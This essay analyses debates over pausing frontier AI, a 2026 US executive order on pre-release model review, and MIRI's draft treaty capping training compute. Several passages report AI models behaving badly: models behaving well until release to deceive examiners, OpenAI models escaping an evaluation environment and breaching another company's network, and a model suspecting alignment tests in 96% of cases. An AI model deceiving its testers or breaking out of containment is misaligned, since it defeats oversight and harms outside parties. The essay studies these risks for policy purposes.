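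Gerald Monroe, commenting on Belrose's essay, thought the history of nuclear weapons counted against Manheim's case because so many countries had built them. In reply, Manheim cited arms-limitation treaties and the successful bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These precedents are weaker than they look. A commenter under Bensinger's post pointed out that manufacturers had alternatives to CFCs, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might have nothing comparable to replace it.

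Belrose also worried that a pause would make safety researchers wait for government approval, since she thought they needed advanced models to experiment on. Manheim had exempted safety research unless it involved building something dangerous. Somebody would have to decide which projects did, so at least the borderline ones would face the delay Belrose feared. Bensinger objected to exempting safety research permanently, because he expected good work on alignment to eventually reveal how to build more capable systems.

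### Barnett: a pause might never end

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divided past moratoriums on technology into those that people quickly lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, an early form of genetic engineering, ended quickly. As Alexander recounts, Barnett also pointed to supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulators so strict that nuclear plant construction almost stopped. Barnett argued that an indefinite AI pause would be substantially worse than a brief one because it would either collapse, releasing the overhang all at once, or need ever harsher international pressure to survive. Manheim's view is nearly the reverse.

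Manheim replied that the treaties under discussion would not be permanent, and that even widely accepted treaties lapse when they become irrelevant. His first wording implied that Barnett had called treaties permanent. Barnett objected, and Manheim apologised and changed it.

The reply is only partly convincing. A rule may well lapse once everyone agrees it is pointless, but strict rules can last for decades when people disagree, as they still do about whether nuclear plants are safe enough. The risk is greatest under Manheim's trigger law if governments never create the international body.

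Barnett was willing to consider licensing, however, which is close to what Manheim proposed. Under either system, a developer could apply for permission instead of waiting for governments to end a general ban. The two men mainly disagree about what should happen before a working regulator exists. Manheim would ban larger models by default, and that ban could become the indefinite pause Barnett feared.

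### McGrath: present harms are the wrong evidence

In the comments on Manheim's first essay, Tom McGrath questioned its evidence that AI was already an emergency. Manheim's examples of harm included MegaSyn, a specialised chemistry model used as a proof of concept for designing chemical weapons. McGrath pointed out that a pause on frontier language models would not affect such systems. He knew of no compelling examples of frontier models causing the harms Manheim described, and he worried that mixing present and future dangers was distorting the debate about releasing models openly.

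Manheim answered that governments would need to track computing power for both kinds of system, and McGrath said this clarified what the proposal covered. This is a reasonable defence of monitoring, but it is incomplete because a specialised model can be dangerous without using much compute. Manheim's registration plan partly addresses this by including smaller models in risky fields. But McGrath was right that present misuse is not a reason to stop anyone training a larger language model.

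Bensinger also thought Manheim's argument from the harm AI already causes was weak, since anyone could reply that today's AI does more good than harm. He would have based the whole case on future systems. That would make the case for the ban clearer, but Manheim also needed an argument for registration and law enforcement that would persuade people who doubted the larger risks.

### Alexander's "regulatory pause"

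Alexander sorted the opinions in the debate into five groups:

- A simple pause asks companies to stop for six months or somewhat longer.
- A surgical pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts only as long as the lead over less careful rivals allows.
- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have made social and political preparations, including an agency to examine frontier models.
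- A total stop aims to halt development altogether, probably for a few decades at most.
- The last group wants no pause.

He put Manheim and Larsen in the third group and described Manheim's proposal as an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold in the United States. Manheim's essay does not mention the FDA. The comparison is useful because the FDA also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, and companies need its permission both to test a new drug on people and to sell it. But a company can invent a drug without the FDA's permission, while Manheim wanted developers to get permission before they created a potentially dangerous model.

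One of Alexander's two worries about the approach was that regulators would be too cautious. He argued that regulation "fails in a predictable direction", preventing good things along with bad ones. New American medicines are mostly safe, for example, but in his view hundreds of thousands of people die because of unnecessary delays in approving them. He thought an AI regulator might slow progress by orders of magnitude or stop it completely, which would be terrible if it only prevented more spam but perhaps acceptable if it prevented human extinction.

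Whether a regulator will be too strict or too lenient is harder to predict than Alexander suggested. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and within two years 346 people had died in two crashes. Manheim feared leniency more, as his concern about weak criteria shows. Companies with a great deal of money at stake and officials worried about China would press an AI regulator to approve models, so his fear seems at least as plausible as Alexander's.

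Alexander also worried that a sufficiently capable model might deceive its examiners by behaving well until they released it, or do harm from inside the test environment before anyone had approved it. Such deception is less hypothetical than it was in 2023, now that models often recognise tests. Manheim's review before training offers some protection against both dangers, because officials can refuse a project before the model exists. But to refuse the right projects, they would have to know in advance which models might deceive them. Alexander thought people who took these dangers seriously might conclude that only a total stop would be enough.

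In an email that Alexander printed in his notes, Holly Elmore objected that he had relied too much on opponents for the distinction between a "mere pause" and a regulatory pause. Campaigners like her mostly wanted a long pause to give researchers time to solve alignment and governments time to write effective rules. If alignment turned out to be impossible, people would at least stay alive in the meantime. She also thought Alexander had treated continued AI development as the default.

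Elmore was right that few serious supporters of a pause wanted six months of waiting with no plan. The distinction between a pause and an approval regime still matters to a developer that can show its model is safe, but until one can, a strict approval regime and a long pause stop the same projects. Manheim credited Elmore with the point that the burden must fall on those who build the systems.

### What the debate changed for Manheim

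In his follow-up, which Alexander quotes in part, Manheim wrote that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been. He thought many opponents objected to something different from what supporters wanted. He also had not expected anyone to argue that AI would be safe by default, or a sizeable group to want to roll AI back to before GPT-4 for safety reasons. Bensinger had already questioned Manheim's claim that people broadly agreed on keeping existing systems, citing staff at the AI company Conjecture who had argued for withdrawing GPT-4.

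Monroe convinced Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than his comparison with nuclear weapons had suggested, but not that it was nearly impossible. Manheim mostly accepted Barnett's claim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Barnett also persuaded him that governments might actually adopt a naive fixed-term pause, and he still had a lower opinion of such a pause than Bensinger did. He adopted Belrose's view that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, and he expected further evidence to bring people closer together.

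None of this changed his conclusion that governments should start negotiating. He argued that treaties take years, and that it is much easier for countries to abandon one if AI turns out to be safe than to agree on one in a hurry.

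## US review before release and a draft treaty to halt development

No country seems to have passed the trigger law that Manheim wanted. At the start of 2025, there was no ban on models larger than GPT-4 and no international body to review them. Two later efforts come closer to parts of his plan. In 2026, the United States government began asking to review the most capable models before release, though it does not review training plans. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked, drafted an international agreement that would stop frontier training altogether.

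### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets the model. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" for early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

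Whether a model is reviewed depends on how good it is at hacking. Agencies had to create a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, consults other officials and then decides which models are over the threshold. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon might therefore not be reviewed. Manheim's trigger law would have covered any model larger than GPT-4, whatever its abilities.

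For now, the framework also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Officials told companies this at a White House meeting on 4 August, according to Gao Ya's (高雅, 2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The gap is strange because these are the models nobody can withdraw if officials find a problem after release.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major models before and after release. The service, which advises Congress, also warned that developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

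The order expressly withholds authority to impose any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on the development or release of models. On paper, Trump ruled out the kind of regime Manheim proposed.

### How voluntary the review is

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to direct Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to a letter to the administration from five members of the U.S. Senate (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. After private negotiations, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

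The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and posed the same risk as models already on the market, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems also lost access to it.

Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. This was the first such request to an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI gave only a small group of approved partners access on 26 June and released the model widely on 9 July, so the request delayed the wide release by about two weeks. Google has since let the government examine 3.5 Flash Cyber before release, and OpenAI did the same with Astra, the first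 model it rated "critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Astra's review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that all this amounts to licensing. He describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. He worries that a president could secretly favour a political ally when choosing trusted partners, or approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk.

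Conner is probably right about the pressure, but the evidence that OpenAI gave in to a threat is weaker. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Anthropic cannot have been punished for refusing to join the framework, because the framework did not exist yet. The Anthropic case does show that the government can take a model off the market at short notice, using powers separate from the voluntary review. Any company deciding whether to cooperate has to take that into account.

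A company also has to decide whether to take part without knowing the rules, unless the White House has briefed it. Officials said in August that they would not publish the framework, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that had not seen the framework might stay away because they knew too little about it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …*, listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models it covers.

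The five senators asked what standards the administration applies, what legal authority it relies on and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They supported government action against dangerous models but wanted Congress to write the rules, partly because unpredictable restrictions might push customers towards Chinese models.

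### Compared with Manheim's plan

The trigger law and the executive order differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. A large model would stay illegal under the trigger law until a reviewer accepted it, whereas the executive order lets a developer release its model if the government doesn't respond. Officials who want to prevent the release have to persuade the company or find another legal power. A developer could obstruct the review and still launch, so the order gives companies much less reason to want a competent reviewer than the trigger law would.

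The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't fill this gap. They require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so developers have to explain how they manage risks but don't need a permit. Gao reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, hopes similar laws in several states will become a model for Congress. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and supports giving the government power to block dangerous deployments, which is much closer to the second half of Manheim's plan. Six companies promised independent audits and internal controls in a joint commitment they signed with the White House, but the commitment is at most "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

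Manheim left his own criteria vague, but he expected countries to negotiate them and safety experts to revise them. With a classified benchmark, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company. A decent argument for keeping the test questions secret is that developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them, but that argument does not apply to the appeal process or the grounds for a delay.

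The lack of review before training is also a practical problem. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network. Models can do this before they are released, so a review just before release would have come too late. Alexander had worried about this kind of harm in 2023. The review Manheim proposes, before training, might have helped if officials had examined the planned test environment and found the weakness, but they could easily have missed it.

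The American review also has no international standing. Manheim wanted a single body whose decisions many countries would accept, whereas the NSA director answers only to the US government. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, so some sharing does happen. But that access does not give Britain or any other country a say in whether an American model is released.

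In that test, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This is a problem for any approval regime, because testers who see good behaviour from a model that suspects a test have less reason to expect the same behaviour in ordinary use. The result doesn't prove that the suspicion made the model behave better.

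The NSA's benchmark should be less affected by this, because a model must be able to hack to score well, and could mislead the testers only by deliberately doing badly. Manheim's review before release is more vulnerable because he wanted developers to show that a model was safe, which depends on what it would choose to do as well as what it can do.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would not leave the decision to a regulator. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Their agreement would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it could be done safely, which they think could take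 decades. People could keep using today's AI systems.

The draft sets two limits on training compute:

| Training compute | Rule for a new training run |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 trillion trillion calculations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 0.01 and 1 trillion trillion | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Above 1 trillion trillion | Prohibited |

The middle row resembles Manheim's regime, but it covers only models that are small by current standards. Training GPT-4 would take about 21 times the upper limit. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 trillion trillion operations to train, would exceed it. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and too high a limit could be disastrous.

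The MIRI draft forbids some training that Manheim would let a reviewer approve. Under Manheim's plan, the company in the earlier example could apply to train a model with ten times GPT-4's compute and might get permission. Under the MIRI draft, the same project would use 210 times the compute limit and would be forbidden however good its safeguards were. The coalition can revise the limits after the agreement takes effect, but it would be deciding how much training to allow worldwide rather than judging one company's plan.

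The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would gradually weaken a cap on compute. The coalition would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check compliance through methods including interviews and whistleblowers. This leaves researchers much less room than Manheim's exemptions for academic and safety research, because publishing a more efficient training method could be illegal even if the researcher never trained a large model. The ban is also harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a few people with a small computer may be able to develop a useful idea.

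### Verification and enforcement

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council, with other countries joining over time. The two countries could independently check each other's compliance. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, power consumption, inspections and reports from insiders to look for existing AI chips. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips so they could check whether people were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later reduce the need for visits.

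The draft treaty would ban anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The limit is probably so low because a large secret cluster could reach the prohibited level of computation quickly. If each H100 does about a thousand trillion useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in a week but would need about two years to reach the prohibited level. A cluster of 10,000 would reach the prohibited level in about 28 hours.

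Enforcement would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, the coalition would "disrupt" attempts to build superintelligence, including in countries that had not joined. This goes much further than Manheim, who expected a treaty's members to resume development if outsiders raced ahead. It is a better answer to Belrose's objection about leaks than Manheim's, but it could lead to a confrontation with any country that refuses to stop.

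Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages. They admit that the political will for it does not exist. They also admit that the agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they still prefer it to a race. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is a good reason to want China in the agreement from the start.

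Gan (2026) argues that growing compute also shortens the time governments have to respond to cheating. Using the same rough figures as above, a country that diverted 10,000 H100s could train a model of GPT-4's size in about 24 days. With 100,000, it would need less than two and a half days. Monthly inspections might catch the smaller operation in progress, but the larger one could easily be finished before inspectors arrived. Halting production of high-end chips, as Manheim suggests, would at least keep the number available for cheating from growing.

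### How the limits could end

The MIRI draft would keep the halt in place until there is a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Manheim also wanted experts to decide when to relax the rules, but he would let them do so for one type of system at a time.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews the main nuclear, biological and environmental agreements and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. Finke considers several ways to decide when to raise a compute limit. An expert council could judge whether the risks had fallen enough, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter, and might refuse to sign if they thought it would overrule them. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but developers who expected the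 limit to lapse could spend the time preparing to expand, which was Manheim's objection to fixed-term pauses.

Finke recommends a compromise in which the signatories would halt development for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at its start. When the period ended, the organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely go ahead. This is better than a plain fixed-term pause because the limits would not end automatically on the set date. But it shares a weakness with Manheim's trigger law, since governments would accept restrictions before anyone had written the test for lifting them. If the organisation could not agree on a test, the halt might continue by default.

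Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match its leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond before the newcomer overtook them. This works only if the newcomer has to build a large data centre first. A lower compute limit can be exceeded with a smaller data centre, and a country might already have one large enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit. Four months' notice could then be far too long for the members who stayed within the limits.
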